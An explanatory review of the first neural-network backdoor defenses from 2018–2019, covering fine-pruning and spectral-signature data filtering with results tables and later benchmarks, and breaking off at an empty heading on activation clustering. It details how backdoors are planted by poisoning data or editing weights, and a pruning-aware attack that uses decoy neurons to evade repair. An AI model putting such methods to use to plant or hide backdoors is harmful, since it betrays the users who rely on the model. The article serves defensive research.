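# The first defenses against neural network backdoors (2018–2019) and what they assumed about the user

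## Users who receive a model or data they cannot check

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that appears only when an input carries a trigger, a mark the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored street-sign classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Only the attacker knows about the sticker, so the model looks good to everyone else.

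Researchers demonstrated such backdoors in 2017, and four of the first defenses came out between May 2018 and May 2019. Two of them assume that the user has a suspect model and a small set of data she trusts. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repairs a model that an outside trainer has returned, and *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) searches a received model for a small trigger. The other two, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) and *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), assume that the user trains the model herself on suspect data from outside, and they filter that data.

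### How a backdoor gets into a network

The models here are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, usually an image, and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list; the label with the highest probability is its answer. Inside is a stack of layers, each made up of many small units, the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming from the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The number that comes out is its activation. For a whole layer the rule is

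aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where a₀ is the image itself, wᵢ holds the weights of layer i, bᵢ the constants, and φ is the non-linear function. A common choice of φ gives zero whenever the sum is negative, so on any given image some neurons are active and others dormant. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color, later ones to more complex shapes. The vector of activations that an input produces in a late hidden layer is its representation, roughly what the network has made of the image just before it settles on a label.

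Training means finding the weights. The trainer supplies images with their correct labels, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels across the whole training set. Nobody writes down a rule for recognizing a stop sign, and it is hard to work one out from the trained weights. The usual quality check is accuracy on a validation set, labeled images that the trainer did not train on. Training from scratch can take weeks on many processors, so people often start from a network that somebody else has trained and train it a little further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. When the new task differs from the old one, it is also called transfer learning, and the user may then replace and retrain only the last few layers.

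Planting a backdoor needs no change to the training algorithm. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, the class he wants triggered inputs to receive. He takes some training images, stamps the trigger on them, changes their labels to the target label and puts them into the training set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what happens next as ordinary training on a loss with two parts:

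total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over the stamped images

Here f is the network, L the loss on one image, y the correct label, x̃ an image stamped with the trigger, and t the target label. Minimizing the first sum trains the network to label ordinary images correctly, and minimizing the second trains it to output the target label whenever the trigger is present. These goals hardly conflict, because the trigger is on every relabeled image and no others, and a large network has enough spare capacity to learn one more feature.

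Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. A validation set measures only clean accuracy because its images carry no trigger, and the user would have to guess the trigger to add it.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, usually computed for one particular image, that fool an honestly trained network by exploiting weaknesses it already has. With a backdoor, the attacker decides on the mistake beforehand and can choose a trigger that suits him, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, that works on many images.

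### Three ways of being handed a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) begins with a user who has data but not the machines to train on it. She sends a training service a description of the network she wants, and the service sends back the weights. She accepts them if accuracy on her own validation set reaches an agreed threshold. A malicious trainer can produce the weights however he likes, for example by adding poisoned images, changing the learning rate or even setting weights by hand. He cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because she has fixed the architecture. The same weights must therefore both classify images and detect the trigger, and training on poisoned data produces such weights without much difficulty.

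For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is otherwise always dark. Gu and his co-authors used the single pixel to test all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. For American traffic signs, they used a trigger about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

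The same paper covers a user who downloads a finished model and adapts it. Here the attacker publishes the backdoored American sign network, and the victim retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Her new network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean American model, so she would have had no reason to suspect a problem. On signs with the trigger, her network scored 61.6% and the comparison network 70.2%. This attack is weaker than the first because the Swedish classes are different, so the attacker's target label does not carry over and the trigger only lowers accuracy. Gu and colleagues had noticed three groups of neurons in the American network that fired only when the trigger was present. Multiplying the weights into those neurons by 20 before publication reduced the Swedish network's accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%,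 but also lowered its clean accuracy by several points.

A downloaded model can also pass through the hands of someone who never trained it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, imagine an attacker who takes a company's published self-driving network, teaches it to make a U-turn at a certain roadside sign, and republishes it. He does not have the original training data, because companies tend to share models and keep the data. The attack gets around this in three steps:

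1. The attacker chooses a shape for the trigger, say a logo, and a well-connected neuron inside the network. He then adjusts the pixels within the shape until that neuron responds strongly. In one case its activation went from 0 to 107.
2. For each label he builds a substitute training image, starting from an average of many faces and changing it until the network is confident of that label. These images mostly do not look like the person concerned, but they serve for training.
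3. He retrains the later layers on the substitutes, once plain with their own labels and once stamped with the target label.

On a public face-recognition network, the altered model identified 95.5% of stamped faces from the original dataset and 100% of stamped faces from elsewhere as the target. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 points, to 75.4%. The attack ran on a laptop, and making the substitute images took most of the time.

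A drop of 2.6 points might deter a careful user, though she would need the original model's score to notice it. An attacker who also trains on the public dataset that people use to compare models can make the altered version score higher than the original. Liu and colleagues did this with a well-known image classifier, raising its score by 2.7 points, and the backdoor worked on 99% of stamped images. A user who picks her model from a leaderboard would then have a reason to prefer the backdoored one.

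In the remaining situation, the attacker tampers only with the training data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weak attacker, who knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few images. An insider on a data-collection team could do this. The victim is an organization that trains its own face-recognition system, for instance to control entry to a building. The attacker adds pictures of people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, all labeled as one employee. With 57 such pictures in a dataset of about 600,000, the trained system identified around 90% of test faces wearing those glasses as that employee. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor, so a tester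 who tried many different accessories would most likely have missed it.

This victim can look at every image she trains on. Chen and his co-authors tried some obvious ways of using that access. Counting images per label did not help, because the clean data was already spread very unevenly across labels. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones in the two attacks they tested. They also tried training the earlier layers of a network on clean data and only the last layer on the poisoned set. The sunglasses attack then needed more poisoned images, but 230 still gave a success rate of 93%.

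| Situation | Who holds the training data | Who runs the training | What the user can inspect | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | The user has her original copy; the trainer has the copy he really uses | The trainer | The returned weights, the activations, accuracy on her own validation set | The trainer's version of the data, and the means to train again herself |
| Downloaded or altered model | The developer or the attacker, who may publish none of it | The developer, perhaps with the attacker retraining afterwards | The weights, the activations, accuracy on public or private test data | The training data, and any assurance about who changed the weights |
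| Poisoned training data | The user, with the attacker's images mixed in | The user | Every image and label, and the model at every stage | Knowledge of which images are bad, and often any data she can trust |

### What each user can do about it

The first two rows of the table cover the received-model setting, in which the user gets a trained model from someone who may have controlled all of its training. The last row covers the received-data setting, in which the user trains the model herself on data that an attacker may have partly altered. Guo and colleagues make nearly the same distinction based on whether the attacker has full or partial control of training. Papers from 2026 still use this distinction. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which deals with language models, treats a defender who trains on outside data separately from one who only receives a model. *Removing the Trigger,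 Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) lists both the downloaded poisoned dataset and the outsourced training job as realistic cases.

The four defenses differ in whether they assume that the attacker trains the model. In the fine-pruning paper, Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with full control over training, and say they deliberately chose the strongest attacker because their paper is about defense. Neural Cleanse covers both outsourced training and downloaded models. Tran and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the user's architecture and training algorithm but "does not train the model". The activation-clustering paper's abstract mentions people who take pre-trained models from a catalog, but its threat model only lets the attacker change some of the training samples and their labels, not the training process or the final model.

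A user who outsources training cannot use a data filter to check the returned model for a backdoor. She can run the images she sent to the trainer through the network and look for anything odd, but the filter will find no poisoned images because her copy never had any. A malicious trainer could have stamped and relabeled images in his own copy, which she will never see, or edited the weights directly without poisoning any data. Someone who downloads a model has the same problem even if a dataset comes with it, since the uploader decides what to post.

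The user who received data has the poisoned images. If she can identify them, she can delete them and retrain, and the new model never learns the trigger. The user who outsourced training did so because she lacked the means to do it herself, so even with a perfect list of the poisoned images, she would still have to repair the model she received.

Guo and colleagues point out that a defender can filter the training set only if she controls the training, while methods that examine or repair a finished model work whether or not she does. A user who has trained a model on suspect data can therefore prune it or search it for a trigger, just as a user who received a finished model can.

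To do that, however, she generally needs a clean sample, meaning correctly labeled, trigger-free data that she holds and trusts. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, assumes she has one under every threat model it considers. This is reasonable for a user who outsources training, since she kept a validation set that the attacker never saw. It is a lot to ask of someone whose data all came from crowdworkers or scraped reviews. Chen and colleagues argued that verifying data is expensive, and presented activation clustering as the first method to detect backdoor poisoning without any verified data.

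## Fine-pruning, May 2018, repairs a model returned by an outside trainer

Liu and colleagues used the outsourcing scenario from BadNets. The trainer may do anything to the data and the weights, but the user fixes the architecture, including the number of neurons in each layer, and tests the returned network on a validation set that the trainer never sees. She can inspect the network's activations and may be able to train it a little further, but she lacks the resources to train it from scratch.

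"Fine-Pruning" tests defenses for this user against rebuilt versions of three published attacks. The first is the sunglasses attack on face recognition, in a network that distinguishes 1,283 people. The second adds a noise pattern to recordings of spoken digits so that the network classifies each digit as the next one up. It used 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones. The third puts a Post-it note on a traffic sign and counts any wrong category as a success, so its success rate is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on marked signs to accuracy on clean signs.

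### Removing the neurons that clean inputs leave idle

Liu and colleagues found that the face and speech networks, like Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, had neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The user does not know the trigger, so she cannot look for these neurons directly. But she can look for neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, and the trigger's neurons should be among them. Pruning works like this:

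1. She runs her validation set through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and a "neuron" here means the whole output of one filter.)
2. She removes the neuron with the lowest average and measures accuracy on the validation set again.
3. She goes on to the next lowest, and stops when accuracy falls below a limit that she set beforehand.

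They chose the last convolutional layer because removing neurons from later layers changes the network's behavior more.

Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowers the attack success rate without reducing accuracy. After that, only neurons that respond to clean inputs are left, and the user stops when accuracy starts to fall.

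In the three networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were pruned. The user cannot measure this drop because she doesn't have the trigger. She can measure only accuracy, so she has to keep pruning until it suffers and hope that the backdoor neurons are gone by then. When Liu and his co-authors stopped pruning after accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

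### How a trainer can get around pruning

Liu and colleagues then took the trainer's side and designed what they call a pruning-aware attack. It has four steps:

1. The trainer trains the network on clean data.
2. He prunes the dormant neurons himself, just as the user would.
3. He retrains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share neurons with the ordinary task. If the smaller network cannot manage both, he puts a neuron back and tries again.
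4. He puts all the pruned neurons back with their old weights, since the user expects the architecture she ordered. He also lowers the constant that each of them adds to its sum, so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

The neurons that the trainer removed in step 2 and then restored are decoys. When the user prunes the most dormant neurons first, she removes these, but the backdoor does not depend on them. The remaining neurons all serve both tasks, so she cannot remove the backdoor without damaging the classifier. The decoys do not reveal the attack either, because they have the same weights as in an honestly trained network and would be dormant there too.

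In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered images. When Liu and his co-authors pruned this network, the attack success rate eventually fell, but by then accuracy was below 23%. In the speech network, pruning enough to bring the attack success rate down to 13% reduced accuracy by 4% under the ordinary attack and by 55% under this one. On traffic signs, the attack success rate stayed high even as accuracy fell. The trainer loses little by using this attack, since his success rate before any pruning was 90% instead of 99% on traffic signs and about the same as under the ordinary attack for faces and speech.

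So a backdoor doesn't need dedicated neurons, though ordinary training on poisoned data tends to produce some. Liu and his co-authors suggest that a trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by making a neuron fire more strongly than usual. Average activation on clean inputs would not reveal either mechanism.

### Why fine-tuning works better after pruning

A user with some skill and a little computing power can also fine-tune the returned network on clean data, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. Fine-tuning the speech network that Liu and colleagues used took less than an hour, while full training can take more than six days.

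On its own, though, fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place. To see why, take a neuron with activation a = max(0, z), where z = w·x + b is its weighted sum, x is what it receives from the layer below, w holds its weights and b is its constant. One step of training changes the weights by

Δw = −η · (∂L/∂a) · [1 if z > 0, otherwise 0] · x

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. If the neuron is dormant, z is negative and the change is zero. The weights that carry its output to the next layer do not change either, because their update is proportional to a, which is also zero. The backdoor neurons are dormant on clean data, so training on clean data leaves them as they were.

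In fine-pruning, the user prunes the model and then fine-tunes it. Against the ordinary attack, pruning removes the backdoor neurons, and fine-tuning recovers the accuracy lost to pruning. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes the decoys. To survive pruning, the trainer has put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate, so fine-tuning changes their weights.

The table shows what they measured. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. (One or two starting figures differ by about a point from the pruning experiment.)

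| Network and attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
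| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

Fine-pruning reduced the ordinary attack's success rate from 77% to 2% for speech and from 99% to 29% for traffic signs. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points, and it rose for the traffic-sign network. The 29% is less bad than it looks, because any misreading of a sign with a Post-it counts as a success for the attacker. The repaired network read these signs correctly about 71% as often as clean ones.

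Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, which should not happen if the backdoor neurons are dormant on every clean face. Perhaps they were dormant only on average. The amount of training may also matter. Liu and his co-authors fine-tuned until the network stopped improving, while Wang and colleagues retrained for a single pass over clean data. After that pass, the attack success rate stayed above 93% in all four of Wang's networks with BadNets-style backdoors, including another face network for 1,283 people, but fell to 11% and 0% in two networks with trojaning backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trojaning attack depends on a few specific neurons, which retraining on clean images can quickly reset.

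The other odd result came from the pruning-aware attack on speech recognition. If pruning removed only decoy neurons, fine-tuning alone should have worked as well as fine-pruning. But fine-tuning left the attack's success rate at 52%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 0%. Pruning may have continued past the decoys into neurons that the backdoor used.

### The choice of defense as a small game

Liu and colleagues treat the user and the trainer as players in a game. The user's score is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate, and the trainer wants that score to be as low as possible. For speech, the scores are:

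| | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| User fine-tunes | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| User fine-prunes | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The score of 0.555, for example, is an accuracy of 0.990 minus an attack success rate of 0.435. If the trainer knows that the user will fine-tune, he picks the pruning-aware attack, which limits her score to 0.468. If he knows that she will fine-prune, he does slightly better with the ordinary attack, which limits her score to 0.968. Fine-pruning gives her a higher score whichever attack he picks. So she fine-prunes, he uses the ordinary attack, and neither can gain by changing plans alone.

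According to the paper, the trainer would respond to fine-tuning with the ordinary attack. The speech scores suggest the opposite, but the traffic-sign scores support the claim. Based on the measurements in the larger table, a user who only fine-tunes a traffic-sign model scores −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning is again better in both cases, with scores of 0.585 and 0.508. For faces, all four scores are about 0.98, so the choice hardly matters.

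The game gives the trainer only two attacks, but a real trainer can invent a third, and Liu and his co-authors describe what it might look like. Fine-tuning is more training that starts from the trainer's weights and adjusts them until the loss on clean data reaches a nearby low point. If the trainer can find weights close to a low point where the backdoor still works, fine-tuning will settle there and the backdoor will survive. They could not rule out that such weights exist, and attackers who control training have since designed models to withstand repair. Liu and his co-authors suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase the backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training from scratch, but they did not know how much would be enough.

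### What the method owes to outsourcing

The fixed architecture matters most to the pruning-aware attack. After step 3, the trainer already has a smaller backdoored network, and he adds the decoys only because the user would notice missing neurons. Someone who publishes a model for download chooses the architecture himself, so he could publish the smaller network unchanged, leaving the user few idle neurons to prune.

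The user is short of computing power, so the repair also has to need little of it. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning took a few minutes on powerful processors, and they estimated that on hardware ten times slower it would still take far less time than training a model from scratch.

Fine-pruning also does not check whether a model has a backdoor. That suits a user who distrusts every model she gets back, since she can fine-prune them all. But she never learns whether her trainer was dishonest, and without the trigger she cannot check that the repair worked. She also loses some accuracy when the model had no backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this loss by applying the same defenses to poisoned networks and to networks with at most ten poisoned images in their training data. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of the latter by 1.05 points on average, and in a separate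 experiment the loss was larger when clean data was scarce.

When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a network for German traffic signs, they found that it "drops model performance rapidly". They also objected that fine-pruning assumes the model is infected, whereas their own method first tests whether it is.

### Better ways to choose which neurons to prune

Such losses may occur partly because clean and backdoor behavior overlap even when nobody has tried to combine them. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) removed filters one at a time from networks with ordinary backdoors. They measured how much each removal reduced the network's ability to classify clean images and its tendency to assign triggered images to the target label. Removing some filters reduced both, so pruning these filters lowers accuracy, while keeping them preserves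 part of the backdoor. Designers of later pruning defenses have therefore looked for better signs of a backdoor neuron than low activity.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, assume the same kind of user. They multiply each neuron's weights and constant by numbers close to 1, chosen to maximize the network's error on clean images. Backdoored networks fail more easily than clean ones, and they tend to misclassify images as the target label even though no image carries a trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron is normally dormant on clean images, but a small increase in its weights or constant can activate it.

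Their defense, adversarial neuron pruning, gives every neuron a number between 0 and 1, called its mask, and looks for the masks that minimize

α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here m holds the masks, w the weights and b the constants. L is the loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by its mask. The maximum is over δ and ξ, the small disturbances to the weights and constants. The first term keeps the network accurate, the second keeps it stable under these disturbances, and α sets the balance between them. Neurons that make the network unstable end up with low masks, and the defender removes those below a threshold without fine-tuning the network afterward.

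The tested network has 4,810 masks and about 11 million weights, so fitting the masks takes little data. With 500 clean images, this method lowered the attack success rate by 96.4 points and accuracy by 1.5 points, on average across six attack variants. Fine-pruning lowered them by 76.3 and 2.0 points. It left a success rate of 5% for the BadNets patch, but 65% for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

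Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, dispense with data altogether. A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a big change in the answer, so some channel inside the network (the output of one filter) must react very strongly to small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a channel measures this: it is the largest possible ratio between the change in the channel's output and the change in the image. Computing it exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper limit. For channel k in layer l, the limit is

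‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

where ‖wₖ‖ measures the size of the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the most that a layer with weights W can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the factors from the layers below, so the defender needs to compare only the channels' own weights. She prunes every channel whose value lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the layer's average. Fine-pruning removes neurons because they do little on clean images. This method removes them because they could do a lot on some image, and she needs no images to find that out.

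### Pruning in recent benchmarks

Researchers still often compare other defenses with fine-pruning, which usually does badly. It was the third most common method for comparison in the 183 papers on defenses that *SoK* reviewed. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested four pruning defenses against 12 known attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and fine-pruning did worst. Seven attacks still worked on more than 60% of triggered images after fine-pruning, compared with one after adversarial neuron pruning and two after the data-free method. Xu and Koffas were not surprised, since fine-pruning follows a standard method for shrinking networks that nobody had tailored to backdoors. Defenses based on fine-tuning generally did better than those based on pruning. Xu and Koffas also built a new attack that spreads the backdoor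 over many neurons during training, and it survived all four pruning methods.

One of the seven attacks that survived fine-pruning was the plain BadNets patch, which still worked on 72% of images. Yet when Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning against BadNets in 2026, it reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less in all 11 runs. The amount of poisoned data may partly explain the difference, since it was 5% of the training data in the 2025 comparison and 10% in the 2026 one.

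More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove, so a malicious trainer has a reason to use less of it. In *BackdoorBench*, a public benchmark that pairs many attacks with many defenses, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 10%. After fine-pruning and other defenses that involve fine-tuning, the attack success rate first rose with the share of poison and then fell sharply. To find out why, they examined one attack closely. With 5% poison, the network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the weights. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more.

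BadNets is also an easy case. Xu and colleagues tried fine-pruning, plain fine-tuning and a third method based on fine-tuning against four attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. Between them, the three methods removed the backdoor in 1 of 69 runs. Adversarial neuron pruning has a better record, but the benchmark overstates its performance because the software chooses the pruning threshold using the attack success rate on test images, which a user without the trigger cannot measure. When the threshold was chosen without this information, the method lowered the accuracy of networks with almost no poison by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

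Liu and his co-authors had tested only convolutional networks and warned that their results might not carry over to others. Results on other tasks have been poor so far. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for networks that both locate and name objects in a picture, no amount of pruning gave an acceptable balance between stopping the attack and preserving detection. Heavy pruning lowered the attack success rate below 50% in three of the detectors, but only because the detectors were breaking down. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports tests on a language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Four pruning strategies left attack success rates between 30% and 38% across two attacks, while fine-tuning alone left 42% and 35%.

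## Spectral signatures and activation clustering, November 2018, filter data received from outside

Fine-pruning is for a user who had someone else train the network. Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) and activation clustering (Chen and colleagues), both from November 2018, are for a user who trains the network herself but distrusts the data. Both groups assume the attacker can tamper with the data but not with the training. Chen and colleagues have in mind malicious data curators and crowdworkers, or anyone who has broken into one of the data sources.

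Both methods run the suspect training set through the network and then change that set, so a user who doesn't hold it can't use them. People often mistakenly describe them as ways to check a received model, perhaps because the activation-clustering paper's abstract mentions people who take models from a catalog. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, correctly lists both under the inspection of poisoned data, which is "only feasible under data collection". *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) calls them dataset filtering.

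Neither method needs a clean sample, whereas one earlier proposal needed between 10,000 and 60,000 verified images of handwritten digits. But a user of spectral signatures must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which she may not know.

### How spectral signatures scores an image

Tran and colleagues start from the fact that a poisoned class contains two populations. Most images labeled "bird" are birds, and a few are, say, airplanes with a colored pixel. The network has to put both under one label, and for the airplanes its only evidence is the pixel. Training should therefore amplify the pixel's effect on the representation until the marked airplanes lie far from the birds. The method looks for that gap:

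1. The user trains a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, she collects the representations of all the images with that label and subtracts their average.
3. She finds the direction in which these centered representations vary most. (In linear algebra, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one representation per row.)
4. She scores each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction, squared.
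5. She removes the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the most poisoned images she thinks there could be.
6. She trains a new network from scratch on what is left.

The score of image xᵢ is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is its representation, R̂ the average representation for its label, and v the direction from step 3.

She doesn't know the target label, so she has to filter every class. Suppose the attacker has added 500 images to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes of 5,000, and she correctly guesses that 500 were added. She then throws out 750 images per class, or 7,500 in all, and at least 7,000 of them are clean. The networks that Tran and colleagues retrained after filtering were still as accurate on clean images as before, at 92% to 93%.

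Simpler scores did not work. On raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, even after Tran and colleagues turned off the random flips and shifts usually applied to training images. In representation space, the length of the vector and its projection onto a random direction each separated clean and poisoned examples slightly, but with much overlap. Several of the later layers gave good results, and Tran and colleagues reported the one where the filter removed the most poison on average. A user who didn't know which examples were poisoned could not choose a layer this way.

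Adding poisoned examples hardly changes the average of a class, but it spreads the class out in one direction. In one experiment, adding marked cars to the cat class changed the length of the average representation from 89.4 to 89.7. The top singular value, which measures the spread along the longest direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031.

### When the longest direction points at the poison

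Tran and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a condition for this to work. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W that of poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W, and let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half. Suppose that neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold along v separates the two groups: less than a share ε of the clean examples lies farther than that from the class average, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lies closer.

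The argument has two parts. Write Δ for the difference between the means, and consider how much the mixed class varies along some direction u of length 1. Part of that variance comes from the spread within each group and is at most σ². The rest comes from the gap between the groups and equals ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)². In the direction of Δ itself, the gap alone contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Since v is the direction of greatest variance, it must do at least as well:

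ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)²

The lemma's condition means that σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this bound and using ε < ½ gives (v·Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖² ≥ 4σ²/ε. The means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v, even if v doesn't point exactly from one mean to the other.

The other part is Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. At most a share ε of either group can be more than σ/√ε from its own mean along v. If the two means are 2σ/√ε apart along v, these ranges do not overlap, so almost all of each group stays on its own side of the midpoint. When poison is rare, the class average lies close to the clean mean, so the poisoned images are the ones far from the average and get the high scores.

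With σ² = 1 and 10% of the class poisoned, the condition requires a squared distance of at least 60 between the means, or a distance of about 7.7. The minimum distance rises to about 11 at 5% and about 24.5 at 1%. Rarer poison has to lie farther from the clean data because a few points add little to the variance unless they are very far out.

Tran and colleagues present the lemma as intuition and say that they made no effort to find the best constants. The lemma also makes the generous assumption that, for clean data, the same limit σ² holds in all directions and is small compared with the gap. If clean bird images differ a lot in some respect, perhaps in their background, v may follow that difference and miss the poison.

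### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues used eight pairs of classes, such as airplanes labeled as birds. The mark was a pixel, an X or an L, in a random place and color. They added 250 or 500 marked images to the target class, amounts they call 5% and 10% because the class has 5,000 clean images.

The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in the paper's main table and left more than 24 in only one. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. The success rate in one run was 8.3%, for example, but a clean network classified 8.0% of the same marked images as the target label.

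The filter did worst on a backdoor with 250 poisoned images and "bird" as the target. It missed 57 of them, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The 57 were evidently too few to teach a new network the trigger. This helps the defender, who only has to remove enough poisoned images for the attack to fail.

A reviewer told Tran and colleagues that their paper contradicted itself about how much poison an attack needs. In one place, 250 images are enough for a successful backdoor, but in another they are too few in the paper's two illustrated examples, because Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as installed only at a success rate of around 90%. The run with a 74.2% success rate falls short of that, so the filter worked least well in a case where the attack had only partly worked.

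The same reviewer asked what happens when a clean class has natural subgroups, such as a class of mammals that contains bears, dogs and cats. In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class called "pets", which increases the clean variation, and adding marked cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs, and the attack success rate fell to 0.3% or less. When marked pets were labeled as cars instead, the filter missed at most six poisoned images. After seeing the reply from Tran and colleagues, the reviewer still wanted more varied data. Cats and dogs are both furry animals, so merging them is not a very severe test.

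The method works less well when there are fewer poisoned images, as the lemma would suggest. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used the same threat model and kind of network as Tran and colleagues, with trucks marked by one colored pixel and labeled as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter removed clean deer and kept the marked trucks. In this experiment, the attack needed more than about 64 poisoned images to work at all, and the filter needed more than about 256 to stop it, so an attacker could succeed with any number well within that range.

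Hayase and colleagues found that the clean images did vary much more in some directions than in others, and that the poison usually differed from them in a direction of low variance. Their own method, SPECTRE, corrects for this before it scores anything:

1. It reduces the representations to a smaller number of dimensions, which it chooses automatically.
2. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with robust statistics, meaning estimators that a minority of bad points cannot pull far off.
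3. It rescales the space so that clean data varies equally in all directions, and any large variation that remains probably comes from poison.
4. It scores each example by a mixture of its overall distance from the center and its distance along the directions that still stand out.

SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% or less in all nine of its experiments with pixel triggers. It also identifies the target class, so the user doesn't have to filter the others, but she must still specify how much poison the data contains.

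### How activation clustering finds a second group

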